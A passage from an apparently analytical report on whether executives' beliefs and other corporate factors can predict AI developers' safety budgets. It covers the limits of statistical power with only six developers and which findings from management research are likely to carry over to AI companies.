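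A forecaster who knows how much each company spent under its previous leader starts with less error. By Wernicke and colleagues' figures, knowing executives' beliefs could remove at most about 30% of the remaining error. AI developers still led by their founders have no previous leader to provide that baseline, though last year's budget could partly replace it.

The normal distribution is a doubtful assumption for so few companies. A safety allocation cannot fall below zero, and one developer with almost no safety staff, or far more than the rest, could dominate the results.

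We also couldn't determine which row of the table is right from data on six developers. With six companies, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.55, a study of six would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. Researchers would need about 24 developers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.55, and about 780 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.10. There are far fewer than 780 frontier AI developers, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from other industries if the link is weak.

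### What carries over best and worst

The finding most likely to hold at AI developers is that employees' values matter more where a company relies on skilled people. Gupta and colleagues' sample included technology firms, and few companies depend on their experts as much as AI developers do. The effects of financial pressure should also carry over fairly well, because managers at AI developers who are close to missing a target have the same reason to cut discretionary spending as managers elsewhere.

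The process safety lessons from Texas City come from only a few accidents, but they concern the relevant kind of danger, rare and severe. They are more useful for judging whether a company's safeguards are real than for predicting the size of its safety budget. The findings on managerial discretion probably carry over in direction only. A leader whom nobody can overrule should have more influence on the budget, but we cannot say how much more because researchers have not studied anything quite like Anthropic's trust.

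The findings on executives' life histories and party donations carry over least well. Executives' childhood experience of disasters accounted for roughly 1.5% of the variation in firms' debt, which would let a forecaster correctly pick the more indebted of two firms about 54% of the time. The difference between executives who gave only to Democrats and those who gave only to Republicans accounted for at most 0.6% of the variation in CSR scores, which would let a forecaster pick the higher-scoring firm about 52% of the time. Both success rates would apply to AI developers only if the effects are real and as large there. Neither finding would be a sensible basis for a forecast about six companies that differ so much in ownership, size and products.
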